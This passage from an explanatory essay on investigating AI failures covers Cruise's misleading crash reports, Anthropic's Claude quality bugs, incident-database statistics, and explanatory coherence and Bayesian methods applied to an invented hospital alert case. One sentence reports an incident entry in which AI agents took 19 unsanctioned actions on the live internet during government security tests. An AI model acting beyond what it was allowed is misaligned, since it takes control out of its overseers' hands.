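Cruise then replaced the wrong story with one that left out the dragging. The clip stopped before it, and so did the company's press statement just before 1 a.m. Quinn Emanuel found that the statement's writers did not yet know about the dragging. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved after the collision. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise met regulators and city officials that day. In the meetings, staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed it. In three of them, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed it out.

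Cruise also had to give the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the dragging out of the reports it filed one day and ten days after the crash. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from the company.

Cruise had left out that its taxi dragged the person it hit, the part of the event for which its software was most clearly responsible. The remaining account described only a collision with someone whom another car threw in front of the taxi, which Cruise describes as unavoidable. The dragging showed that there was a fault for engineers to find. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car had classified the collision as a side impact and so pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed,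 because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

### Complaints that turned out to be true

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant, had got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) describes everything from general grumbling to detailed bug reports, mostly about computer code. Such complaints are easy to discount because answers vary anyway, and people who have read that a product is declining may notice more of its mistakes. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August and found three faults in the infrastructure that runs the model:

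- From 5 August, some requests to one model, Sonnet 4, went to servers configured for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally made models choose very unlikely words, such as Thai ones in the middle of an English answer.
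- In late August, new code exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. The bug could make a model drop the most probable next word.

The first fault shows how users could be right while the averages looked fine. Suppose 1,000 people send ten requests each, and 80 of the 10,000 requests (0.8%) go to the wrong server. Because the routing was "sticky", anyone who reached the wrong server was likely to stay there. In the extreme case, eight people get all 80 bad requests, while the other 992 notice nothing and might dismiss the complaints.

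Anthropic's tests missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public notices, the company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

Anthropic had mistaken these complaints for noise but had not openly denied them. A clearer case of wrongful dismissal came in spring 2026, when people complained about Claude Code, its programming tool. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame. Anthropic disputes that it lacked transparency. It eventually traced the complaints to three product changes, described in its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.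 One contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning during a session. Staff had trouble reproducing it, partly because of an unrelated experiment running only inside the company. When investigators use a different version from the people complaining, failing to reproduce a fault is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

The confirmed faults do not vindicate every complaint, since Anthropic showed that they existed without matching them to individual bad answers.

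### Four checks

Investigators can start by tracing a report to its earliest source, because details can change in retelling. The tank essay gives another example of this. A 2017 article described a network that was supposed to distinguish wolves from dogs but had learned to look for snow. The network was real, but the article presented its flaw as an accident. In the original 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues explain that they trained the bad classifier on purpose to see whether people would spot the problem. Tracing sources also prevents double counting, because ten articles about Hamilton's speech all rely on one person's account.

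Next, they should ask what each person could have observed. Claude's users could tell that something had gone wrong but not what caused it, because a routing error isn't visible in a chat window. Even people in the same room can miss the important part. Cruise's chief legal officer attended the meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, but told Quinn Emanuel that he had mostly watched the officials' reactions instead of the video. Several colleagues believed that the officials had seen the whole video, but the officials said that what they saw ended before the dragging.

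A record made at the time can settle such disputes, but only if it includes the disputed fact. A forensic review could not establish which video Cruise had shown the department. Cruise's incident database recorded which employees had opened it, but not whether they had looked at the photos showing that the car had moved. A missing record is evidence against an event only if the event would have produced one. Data recovered from a crashed car are valuable because the car records them automatically, whether or not anyone wants to disclose what happened.

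Finally, investigators should ask what each reporter gains. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people from Cruise but no regulators, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The admission doesn't flatly contradict the firm's finding, because the charge concerned a written report and Cruise's summary applies the finding to the spoken briefings. The admission carries more weight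 than the finding because it went against Cruise's interest, though Cruise also gained from it by deferring prosecution.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic. Its admission of the bugs is credible because it embarrassed the company. Its statement that it never reduces quality because of demand served its interests, and outsiders cannot check it, but neither makes it false. Cruise also served its interests when it truthfully told journalists that the Nissan hit the woman first.

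### Inferring causes from public reports

Outsiders often have nothing but published accounts. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, collects these, and Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, propose a way to infer technical causes from them. Their annotators begin with what outsiders can most easily know:

1. **Goal.** They read the reports, *I*, and label what the system was for, *G*, such as translation. Reports nearly always make this clear.
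2. **Method.** They look up earlier incidents with the same goal and see which methods, *M*ₕ, other annotators recorded. Combining these with expert knowledge, *T*, they infer the likely method *M* from (*I*, *G*, *M*ₕ, *T*).
3. **Failure cause.** They use the method label to update the set of similar incidents and see which failure causes, *F*ₕ, it contains. They then infer the likely cause *F* from (*I*, *G*, *M*, *F*ₕ, *T*). It might be "distributional bias", for example, or "concept drift", which usually means that the world has changed since training.

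Annotators link each label to passages in the reports and explain their reasoning. They mark the label "known" if they are nearly certain, or "potential" if their confidence is only above average.

In their first trial, Pittaras and McGregor labeled the goals, methods and failure causes of 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database at the time. They marked 48.68% of the labels as known, but that share includes goals, which are easier to identify. Incidents averaged 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes, or about 304 labels in all, about 148 of them known. If all of the roughly 49 goal labels were known, only about 39% of the method and cause labels were.

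A "potential" cause is a hypothesis worth testing. It can help an engineer whose translation tool is failing find similar failures and decide what to examine first. It can't confirm a diagnosis, because the annotators could not examine the systems and the paper does not compare their labels with causes established by other means.

The labels are not independent either. Suppose annotators have good evidence that unrepresentative data caused two face-recognition failures, and then use those two as a guide for labelling ten more with thin reports. The database could end up with twelve failures under that cause but good evidence for only two. The failure causes are also all technical, so none of them covers a false report. This matters in practice because the AI Incident Database's *Report 422* lists the essay debunking the tank story under an incident called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks".

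### Why counts of causes are not rates

Even perfect labels would describe only the failures that somebody reported. Let *n*ᵢ be the number of failures with cause *i*, and *r*ᵢ the fraction of them that reach the database. The share of the database with that cause is then

*n*ᵢ*r*ᵢ ÷ Σ *n*ₖ*r*ₖ

where the sum covers all causes. Suppose wrong objectives and data faults each cause 100 failures, but 5% of the first group and 20% of the second become public. The database will contain 5 wrong objectives and 20 data faults, so data faults will appear to cause 80% of failures when they really cause half.

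Some AI failures are probably reported more often than others. When a car drags someone down a city street, people see it happen, but no individual patient could have noticed the bias in the health-cost algorithm. Failures that make good stories are also more likely to be reported, as the tank and drone failures were even though neither happened.

Counts from the AI Incident Database can also mislead. Its *Incident 1633* covers 19 unsanctioned actions that AI agents reportedly took on the live internet during British government security tests in July 2026. The database counts all 19 as one incident, with four reports attached, while the incident in which a robot killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant has 27 reports. The editors also group later cases with the same system, causes and harms as "variants" of the first. This keeps the catalogue readable, but it means the number of incidents can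 understate how often a failure recurs, and the number of reports mostly reflects publicity.

A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of miles driven or questions answered. Cruise said that the October crash was its first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles. That gives both numbers, but one injury is far too few for a reliable rate. NHTSA's settlement with the company requires it to report its mileage, how many vehicles it is operating and whether they have drivers. Pittaras and McGregor note that aviation has long had mandatory incident reporting and AI has no equivalent. Mandatory reports would bring the fractions *r*ᵢ closer together, but only if companies fill them in properly, and Cruise also had to amend its reports on four other crashes.

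## How does reasoning by explanatory coherence choose between rival causes?

After checking the objective, the data and the report separately, investigators may still have three explanations that each account for part of the evidence. Explanatory coherence is a method for choosing between them. Investigators list the facts and hypotheses, mark which statements support each other and which conflict, and accept the combination that fits together best. The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed the theory in *Explanatory coherence* (1989) to describe how scientists choose between theories and how people reason in everyday life.

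In *Can ChatGPT Make Explanatory Inferences?* (2024), Thagard describes explanatory inference as both creating and evaluating hypotheses. Explanatory coherence covers only the evaluation, so it can't supply a cause that nobody has thought of.

### The seven principles

Thagard has revised the principles since 1989. The version in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (1997) has seven, and each has a counterpart in AI failures:

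1. Symmetry: support between two statements runs both ways. In the sepsis case, the blank lactate readings make missed alerts easier to believe, and the missed alerts make a faulty feed easier to believe.
2. Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and hypotheses that jointly explain something cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker each link becomes. If it takes both the billing label and the blank lactate to explain a missed alert, each gets less support from it than a single sufficient cause would.
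3. Analogy: similar hypotheses that explain similar facts cohere. An algorithm trained on medical costs underrated patients whose care cost little, which makes it more plausible that a tool trained on bills underrates patients nobody billed for.
4. Data priority: a statement that reports an observation is acceptable to some degree on its own. An alert log with six entries counts for something before anyone explains it, though investigators may still reject it.
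5. Contradiction: statements that can't both be true conflict. "The tool sent no alerts" conflicts with "the tool sent six alerts".
6. Competition: hypotheses that explain the same fact conflict, unless one helps to explain the other or they explain something together. A training change and a faulty system message could each explain GPT-4o's flattery, so they compete until somebody shows that they worked together.
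7. Acceptability: whether to accept a statement depends on how well it coheres with all the others, and a hypothesis that explains only a few of the relevant facts loses support. The routing error in Claude's servers explains why a few users got many bad answers, but not the Thai words in English replies, so it is a poor explanation of the complaints as a whole.

The method depends almost entirely on what counts as explaining, which Thagard leaves to the user's judgement. "Explain" has to mean more than "imply", because otherwise anyone could attach an irrelevant statement to a good explanation and give it a share of the support. Thagard imagines a scientist who tells a conference that general relativity and today's baseball scores together explain the motion of the planets. Someone investigating an AI failure can make the same mistake less obviously, for instance by adding "the developers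 were in a hurry" to the explanation of every fault without showing what the hurry changed.

Competition is the most debatable principle to apply to AI failures. Thagard first tried to extend the principle of contradiction to rival hypotheses that could both be true, then added competition to cover them. For example, both a meteorite and a fall in sea level could have killed the dinosaurs, but scientists generally treat these as competing explanations. Thagard accepts that many events have several causes, and that a patient's symptoms may come from more than one disease. Competition is therefore only a default assumption, and investigators have to decide when to drop it.

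### A kidney alert that missed ten patients

A small invented case is enough to show how the method works. A ward reports that a hospital's kidney-failure alert missed ten patients, and investigators consider three hypotheses:

- M, misspecification: the developers trained the tool to predict a billing code.
- D, data fault: a laboratory feed sent the tool stale or missing values.
- R, misreporting: the ward's report is wrong, at least in part.

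They start from four facts, and mark a 1 wherever a hypothesis would explain a fact.

| Fact | M | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: the ward made the report | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F2: alerts fell when the feed changed | – | 1 | – |
| F3: most of the missed patients lack the billing code | 1 | – | – |
| F4: the log has no entry for four of the patients | – | 1 | 1 |

The data fault would explain F4 if the tool skips patients who have no laboratory values. Misreporting would explain it if the ward listed four patients whom the tool was never monitoring. Misspecification doesn't explain it, because a tool with the wrong objective would still score these patients and record the scores.

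D explains three facts and M and R explain two each, so counting alone would favour D. But D does not explain F3, and counting would not show whether a second cause was also at work.

### How ECHO works

Thagard wrote a program called ECHO that applies the principles using a small neural network. The user tells it which hypotheses explain which facts and which statements contradict each other. It then works as follows:

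1. ECHO creates a unit for every statement, with an activation that starts at 0 and can range from −1 (complete rejection) to 1 (complete acceptance).
2. It joins statements that cohere with an excitatory link, which has a weight of 0.04 by default. It joins statements that conflict with an inhibitory link, which has a weight of −0.06.
3. It joins each observed fact to a special evidence unit, whose activation always stays at 1. This is how it gives priority to data.
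4. It recalculates every unit at once, and repeats this until the activations stop changing.
5. It accepts the statements whose units finish above a threshold, usually 0, and rejects the rest.

In each cycle, unit *j* receives a net input from the units linked to it:

net*ⱼ* = Σ *wᵢⱼaᵢ*(*t*)

Here *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of the link between units *i* and *j*, and *aᵢ*(*t*) is the activation of unit *i* at cycle *t*. The new activation is

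*aⱼ*(*t* + 1) = 0.95*aⱼ*(*t*) + net*ⱼ*(1 − *aⱼ*(*t*)) if net*ⱼ* is positive

*aⱼ*(*t* + 1) = 0.95*aⱼ*(*t*) + net*ⱼ*(*aⱼ*(*t*) + 1) otherwise

The 0.95 means that a unit loses 5% of its activation per cycle unless other units offset the loss. The bracketed terms shrink as a unit's activation approaches 1 or −1, which keeps it within those limits.

In the first cycle of the kidney case, the evidence unit raises each fact to 0.04, while the hypotheses stay at 0. In the second cycle, D receives 0.04 × 0.04 from each of its three facts and rises to 0.0048. M and R, with two facts each, rise to 0.0032. From then on, the three hypotheses also lower each other's activation, and each fact gets extra activation from the hypotheses that explain it. The network settles with D at about 0.56, R at 0.37 and M at −0.27, so ECHO accepts the data fault and the misreporting and rejects the misspecification.

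R and M each explain two facts, but R does much better because it shares F4 with D, the strongest hypothesis. D raises F4, and F4 passes some of that activation on to R. M gets no such help with F3, which it alone explains. That is a weak reason to prefer R, since rejecting M leaves F3 unexplained, and nobody would notice this problem from the final activations alone.

Thagard chose the default weights. For most of the main examples, he ran ECHO 1,000 times with weights and decay between 0.01 and 0.1, and found that it worked well as long as excitation was low relative to inhibition. A network is not guaranteed to settle, because activation can keep circulating, but Thagard's networks did settle in practice.

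### Finding the best split

In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997), Thagard and the computer scientist Karsten Verbeurgt separate the problem from the program. They start with a coherence graph, a network whose points are statements and whose weighted links are positive for support and negative for conflict. The task is to divide the statements into an accepted group and a rejected group. A positive link is satisfied when both of its statements are in the same group, and a negative link when they are in different groups. The coherence of a split is

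*W* = the sum of the weights of all satisfied links

and the best split is the one with the greatest *W*. It may leave some links unsatisfied, since the links often pull in different directions.

Suppose that in the kidney case each explanation link has a weight of 1, each of the three conflicts between hypotheses has a weight of 2, and all the facts are accepted. An explanation link then counts if its hypothesis is accepted, and a conflict counts if exactly one of its two hypotheses is accepted. For example, accepting M and D but not R gives a total of 9, with 2 for M's links, 3 for D's links, and 2 for each of their conflicts with R. The conflict between M and D adds nothing because both are accepted.

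| Accepted | Explanation links | Conflicts | Total | Total without F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| R | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| M + D | 5 | 4 | **9** | **8** |
| M + R | 4 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| D + R | 5 | 4 | **9** | 7 |
| M + D + R | 7 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

With all four facts, M + D ties with D + R. Both leading splits include the data fault, so the investigators can set it aside for now and look for evidence that separates misspecification from misreporting. F4 is an obvious place to look because it supports R and not M.

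Suppose they recover a fuller log, which shows that the tool did score the four patients. F4 was false, so they drop it and its two links. M + D now leads with 8, and the next best splits have 7. In ECHO, removing F4 makes M and D both settle at about 0.44 and R at −0.39, which reverses the result for two of the three hypotheses.

Fixing the facts as accepted simplified the arithmetic, but it also meant that the method could not have rejected F4 by itself. Thagard and Verbeurgt call a problem set up this way a foundational coherence problem. They prefer a discriminating coherence problem, in which observations are favored but can still be rejected. That suits AI investigations better because a log can be incomplete, as F4 shows.

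### Why two of the three tend to win

In both columns of totals, the best answer accepts two hypotheses. This isn't a coincidence of the evidence. If *n* hypotheses all conflict with each other, every conflict weighs *w*, and investigators accept *k* of them, then the satisfied conflicts are worth

*k*(*n* − *k*)*w*

With three rivals, accepting one satisfies conflicts with a total weight of 2*w*, and so does accepting two. Accepting a second hypothesis therefore loses no weight, and it adds weight if that hypothesis explains even one fact. Making the conflicts stronger does not help. Even if each weighed 200, a pair would still score higher than either of its members alone. With only two rivals, accepting both loses the one conflict between them, so the method behaves more as people would expect. With four, accepting two satisfies the most conflicts.

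Accepting two hypotheses is right when both can be true. The sepsis tool, for example, had both a bad label and a bad feed, and a report can be partly wrong but still describe a real failure. Sometimes only one hypothesis can be true, as when investigators don't know which of three model versions produced a chat assistant's dangerous answer. They should then compare only the splits that accept a single hypothesis. In the kidney case, that rule would pick D with all four facts (7 against 6 and 6) and leave M and D tied without F4.

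The competition principle offers another remedy. If the investigators think that the label and the feed worked together to lower patients' scores, M and D are not rivals and the conflict between them should be removed. With all four facts, M + D then still scores 9, but D + R falls to 7. Changing the judgment about whether M and D compete therefore breaks the tie without new evidence, before anyone has recovered the log.

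Such a graph can't represent some conflicts, because each link joins only two statements. For example, any two of the statements "this patient was on the ward", "the tool scored everyone on the ward" and "the tool did not score this patient" can be true together, but not all three. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that their version can't represent this kind of conflict, and investigators who meet one would have to rule out the impossible combination by hand.

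### Why large cases are hard

With the facts fixed, there are only 2³ = 8 ways to split three hypotheses into accepted and rejected, few enough to check on paper. Each additional open statement doubles the number. Twelve open statements give 4,096 splits, which a computer can check quickly, but 100 give about 1.27 × 10³⁰, too many to check one by one.

An exact method is unlikely to avoid this growth. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the coherence problem is at least as hard as MAX CUT, the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. A fast, exact method for every coherence problem would also solve MAX CUT and a class of other problems for which nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

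People facing large cases therefore have to approximate. The simplest approach takes one statement at a time and accepts or rejects it, whichever satisfies more weight, so the result depends on the order of the statements. In the kidney case with all four facts, an investigator who starts with M always ends up with M + D, while one who starts with R always ends up with D + R. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest that this approach may partly describe how people with limited attention and memory reason. If so, two competent investigators could disagree just because they read the file in a different order.

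A greedy method starts from a random split and keeps moving whichever statement raises *W* most, until no single move helps. In Thagard and Verbeurgt's tests, it mostly agreed with ECHO except on ties. Another method, semidefinite programming, guarantees an average of at least 87.8% of the best possible weight. In the kidney case, M + R exceeds that figure, scoring 8 out of a possible 9, or 88.9%, but it omits the one cause that both of the best splits include. Investigators therefore need the exact answer when the leading explanations are close.

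*The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, by van Rooij and Wright, also criticizes the approximations as psychology, arguing that Thagard and Verbeurgt's account of human reasoning contains conceptual confusions. This dispute doesn't affect an investigation whose graph is small enough to solve exactly, and most of the AI failures described so far would need only a few hypotheses.

### Scientific and legal disputes

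By 1997, researchers had run ECHO on more than a dozen scientific and legal cases, some with over 150 statements. The cases included Copernicus against Ptolemy, Newton against Descartes, Darwin's argument for evolution against creationism, and Lavoisier's argument for oxygen against phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

These cases show that the principles can reproduce well-known judgements, which is harder than it looks. When the philosopher Clark Glymour suggested replacing ECHO's calculation with a few simple equations, Thagard found that the equations led to accepting parts of Ptolemy's astronomy over Copernicus's. But whoever enters a historical dispute into ECHO already knows who won, and could easily favour the winner without meaning to when listing each side's explanations. A fairer test would have people build the graph before they know the answer.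 Experiments have found that ECHO-style activations correlate strongly with people's confidence in an explanation. This supports the theory as a description of how people judge explanations, but doesn't show that those judgements are correct.

Legal scholars have taken up the approach because trials present the same problem of incomplete evidence and rival stories. *Coherence and probability in legal evidence* lists Thagard's theory among several that evaluate evidence by coherence, including scenario theory, which is associated with Peter van Koppen. AI researchers also used the approach early on. In *On the Role of Coherence in Abductive Explanation*, Ng and Mooney (1990) made explanatory coherence their main measure for ranking explanations in computer interpretation of text.

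The application closest to an accident investigation concerns the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air flight 655 on 3 July 1988. In 1992, Thagard modelled the captain's decision about whether an aircraft leaving an airfield used by both civilians and the military was an airliner or an F-14 about to attack. He took the evidence almost word for word from the official investigation report. The main part of the graph had 21 statements and 36 links, and he drew all of it by hand.

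### Letting language models build the graph

Drawing the links by hand takes time and lets the investigator's preferences influence them, so researchers have tried using language models instead. The model only judges how pairs of statements relate, and an ordinary algorithm finds the best split. One attraction is that the model doesn't have to choose the explanation itself. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that training rewards language models for text that people find compelling, which may produce explanations that are elegant but not likely to be true.

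Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, tested whether language models can accurately identify the links between statements. They generated a random graph, then wrote statements to match it. For two statements that should conflict, they might write "the living room is hot" and "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold". A model saw only the statements and had to reconstruct the graph's links. Because the researchers had made the graph, they knew the right answer, which is rare in work on coherence.

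The test used 76 graphs, each with 5 to 23 statements. Half were sparse, with links between about a fifth of the possible pairs of statements, and half were dense, with links between nearly three-quarters. The researchers tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 and scored them with F₁, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

| Model | Sparse graphs | Dense graphs |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.92 | 0.62 |
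| o1-mini | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Even the best models did much worse on dense graphs. Adding uncertainty to the statements made little difference. A few models occasionally added statements that were not in the list, and Huntsman and Thomas excluded those attempts because a program can easily detect the additions. All nine models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The statements were also far simpler than anything in an incident file, where people can reasonably disagree about whether two sentences conflict.

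A score of 0.9 may not be enough when the explanations are close. In the kidney case without F4, M + D leads by one point. If a model overlooked the link between M and F3, M + D would drop to 7 and tie with D + R again.

Huntsman and Thomas also had ChatGPT 4 rate each of the 36 links in the *Vincennes* graph ten times, and called its performance "superhuman" on very little evidence. They thought the model's ratings made more sense than Thagard's in the four largest disagreements. For example, Thagard had marked "the aircraft was an F-14" and "the aircraft was taking off" as conflicting, though they are obviously compatible. But Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, adds that Thagard knew this pair and one other were compatible and treated them as conflicting for technical reasons. That leaves two disagreements as evidence, both judged by the people who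 ran the test.

Huntsman's models rate whether statements are consistent, while most of Thagard's links depend on whether one statement explains another. A stale laboratory feed, for example, is consistent with missed patients lacking a billing code, but it doesn't explain why they lack it. A graph based on consistency could therefore count F3 in favor of D, even though only M explains F3. It could also leave out the rivalry between M and D, since both can be true. An investigator who wants explanatory coherence would have to ask the model which statements explain which, and the 2025 benchmark didn't test that.

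For real arguments, Huntsman's procedure has four steps:

1. A language model extracts the main statements from a transcript or report.
2. A model rates the consistency of every related pair from 0 to 10, with instructions to ignore whether the statements are true. Huntsman usually repeats this 25 to 50 times.
3. The median of the ratings gives each link its weight, which reduces the effect of any odd answer.
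4. An algorithm finds the best split.

Swapping the accepted and rejected groups satisfies exactly the same links, so something outside the graph has to determine which group to believe. Huntsman uses data priority, accepting whichever group contains the well-established facts. If there are no such facts, a person has to choose.

Huntsman tried the procedure on *Brown v. Board of Education*, the American case that ended legal segregation in public schools. The model drew 22 statements from the oral argument. The best split grouped three statements by Paul Wilson, who was defending segregation for Kansas, with the case against segregation, including his concession that the "separate but equal" doctrine might not be valid. Huntsman says this mirrors the court's reasoning, and the split does reveal a real weakness in Wilson's position. But the case is so famous that the model's training data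 almost certainly included the outcome, and the instruction to ignore the truth may not have removed that influence.

*Coherence-driven inference for cybersecurity* (Huntsman, 2025) describes a small computer break-in, the closest example to an AI incident. Logs showed that someone on one machine had run commands useful to an intruder, and that the same machine had tried to log in to another under many usernames, failing repeatedly before it succeeded. The graph contained seven background facts and observations, along with two hypotheses, first that an attack of this kind had succeeded and second that it had not. The model o1-mini built the graph 15 times, and the best split of the median graph rejected only the second hypothesis.

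That is a sensible conclusion, but the second hypothesis is just the denial of the first and offers no other explanation of the logs. An authorised security test could leave very similar entries, and investigators would need to add it as a rival before they could learn much from the result. Huntsman calls the examples "rather simple and artificial" and notes that nobody has yet worked out how to fit the automated method into people's normal work.

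No published investigation of an AI incident appears to have used explanatory coherence formally, with an explicit graph and a calculated best split. Investigators routinely compare hypotheses informally, and OpenAI and Anthropic both considered several causes at once in their accounts of what went wrong. But neither company published a list of which facts each cause did and did not explain. A table like the one for the kidney alert would take an afternoon to make, and it would let outsiders dispute individual links instead of accepting or rejecting the whole account.

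## When does the most coherent explanation mislead?

A false account can be coherent. Cruise's first description of its San Francisco crash contained no contradictions, but it left out that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. Checking the description for consistency would not have revealed the omission.

Defenders of coherence reply that, under Thagard's principle of data priority, a story has to fit the evidence as well as itself. How much that helps depends on where the observations come from. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, shows why an explanation earns more credit for covering different kinds of facts. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally probable and explain fact E₁ equally well, but only the second explains E₂. The second comes out ahead if

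P(E₂ | H₁ and E₁) < P(E₂ | H₂ and E₁)

If E₁ already leads everyone to expect E₂, the two sides are nearly equal and E₂ adds almost nothing. For example, two entries from one faulty log cohere with each other and with whatever explains them, but they amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

### Bayes' rule and the kidney alert

The main alternative to coherence is Bayes' rule, which calculates how far each new fact should shift an investigator's confidence. For rival causes A and B and a fact E, it says

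P(A | E) ÷ P(B | E) = [P(A) ÷ P(B)] × [P(E | A) ÷ P(E | B)]

The left side is the odds of A against B once the investigator knows E. The first bracket is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable E would be under each cause. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however well both causes explain E.

In the invented kidney case, the investigators suspect a bad label (M), a bad laboratory feed (D) or a mistaken report (R). Suppose they assume that exactly one of these is the cause, and settle on these numbers, which are also invented:

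| | M | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| F2: alerts fell when the feed changed | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| F3: most of the missed patients lack the billing code | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| F4: the log has no entry for four of the patients | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

F1, the ward's report, is equally likely under all three causes, so it drops out. If the other facts are independent of each other once the cause is fixed, the investigators can multiply the ratios. The odds of D against M are

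(0.5 ÷ 0.3) × (0.6 ÷ 0.1) × (0.2 ÷ 0.7) × (0.4 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 22.9

and the odds of D against R are 10. That gives probabilities of about 0.04 for M, 0.87 for D and 0.09 for R.

The fuller log then shows that F4 was false, because it does have entries for the four patients. The coherence calculation only dropped F4, but Bayes' rule also uses the presence of these entries, which has likelihoods of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.4 under the three explanations. The explanations' probabilities become about 0.35, 0.63 and 0.03.

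D still leads M, but mostly because of the prior odds of 1.67. The three facts now multiply D's odds against M by only 1.08. The coherence calculation left the two level at this point. So the two methods agree about what the facts show, and their results differ because the coherence calculation leaves out what the investigators believed before they saw any facts.

The independence assumption may matter more than either. If F2 came from the same incomplete log as F4, then both facts that pointed to the feed came from one bad source, and the alerts may never have fallen. Without F2, the probabilities are about 0.72 for M, 0.22 for D and 0.06 for R.

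### Two causes at once

The label and the feed can both be bad, so the investigators should add "M and D" as a fourth possibility. Suppose they give it a prior of 0.1 and shrink the others to 0.27, 0.45 and 0.18. If both faults are present, F2 and F4 are as likely as under D, and F3 is as likely as under M.

| Cause | With F4 | F4 false |
|---|---|---|
| M only | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| D only | 0.52 | 0.42 |
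| R | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| M and D | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Adding F4 raises the probability that the label is bad, alone or together with the feed, from 0.04 to 0.43, even though the facts are the same. In the earlier calculation, all the evidence for a bad feed had to count against a bad label, so a hospital that relied on that calculation would have seen little reason to retrain the tool.

The joint cause becomes more probable than D alone once its prior exceeds one in eight. One way to estimate that prior is from the record of past failures. Dellsén describes an argument by the philosopher Marc Lange: if the electronic devices in someone's home have nearly always failed because of one component, it is reasonable to expect one faulty component next time. By the same reasoning, a company whose earlier incidents involved several overlapping faults, as Anthropic's did in 2025, should give the joint cause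 a higher prior.

Bayes' rule also takes more work to apply when causes can occur together. Three causes that can each be present or absent make eight combinations, and in principle each fact needs a likelihood under all eight.

### Who chooses the numbers?

Critics of coherence often complain that the investigator chooses the weights. *Coherence and probability in legal evidence* notes that Thagard gives no criteria for setting them. In the kidney graph with all four facts, M + D tied with D + R only because every explanation link had a weight of 1. An investigator who thought the label explained F3 especially well could have raised that link to 1.1, which would have broken the tie in favour of M + D. Raising the link between R and F4 instead would have favoured D + R.

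Bayes' rule needs the same judgements, but people have to state them as claims about the world. The 0.2 for F3 under D means a one in five chance of finding that most of the missed patients lack the code even if the label is sound. Someone could check that against other patients' records. But nobody has measured most of the other numbers, and an answer like 0.87 looks far more exact than the estimates behind it. With either method, investigators can vary their numbers within reasonable limits and see whether the same cause still ranks first. In the kidney case without F4, the top-ranked cause changes when they do this.

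In 2004, Thagard compared the two approaches as models of legal reasoning, using the trials of Claus von Bülow, and preferred explanatory coherence on psychological and computational grounds. Many Bayesians think that coherence is just a vague description of probability. Christian Dahlman, a Bayesian, and Anne Ruth Mackor, who works on scenario theory, examined this claim in *Coherence and probability in legal evidence*. They count two statements as coherent if each makes the other more probable, and use this definition to translate most of Thagard's principles into probability. Competition, for example, becomes "explaining away". Once investigators know that the feed was blank, they have less reason to blame a missed alert on a bad label. Dahlman and Mackor could not translate analogy, because Thagard does not define "similar".

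Dahlman and Mackor agreed on the translation but disagreed about what it implied. Dahlman concluded that the language of probability is better because it is more precise. Mackor did not think this made the probabilistic approach superior. People find it easier to judge whether an explanation is simple or complete than to supply a prior, so a method built on those judgements may be more useful in practice. For an AI incident, it seems useful to apply both methods, using a coherence graph to find out what people disagree about and Bayes' rule to find out whether the disagreement matters.

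There is also some evidence that favouring good explanations works. The philosopher Igor Douven proposes a modified Bayes' rule that gives a bonus to whichever hypothesis best explains the new evidence, at the expense of the rest. Bas van Fraassen objected that anyone who updates this way could accept a series of bets, each apparently fair at the time, that together guarantee a loss. Douven replies that this is a minor drawback if the rule has other benefits. He tested the rule in computer simulations where agents tried to work out a coin's bias. Dellsén reports that agents who used the bonus tended to become confident of the right answer much faster than ordinary Bayesians, but also gave high probabilities to wrong answers more often.

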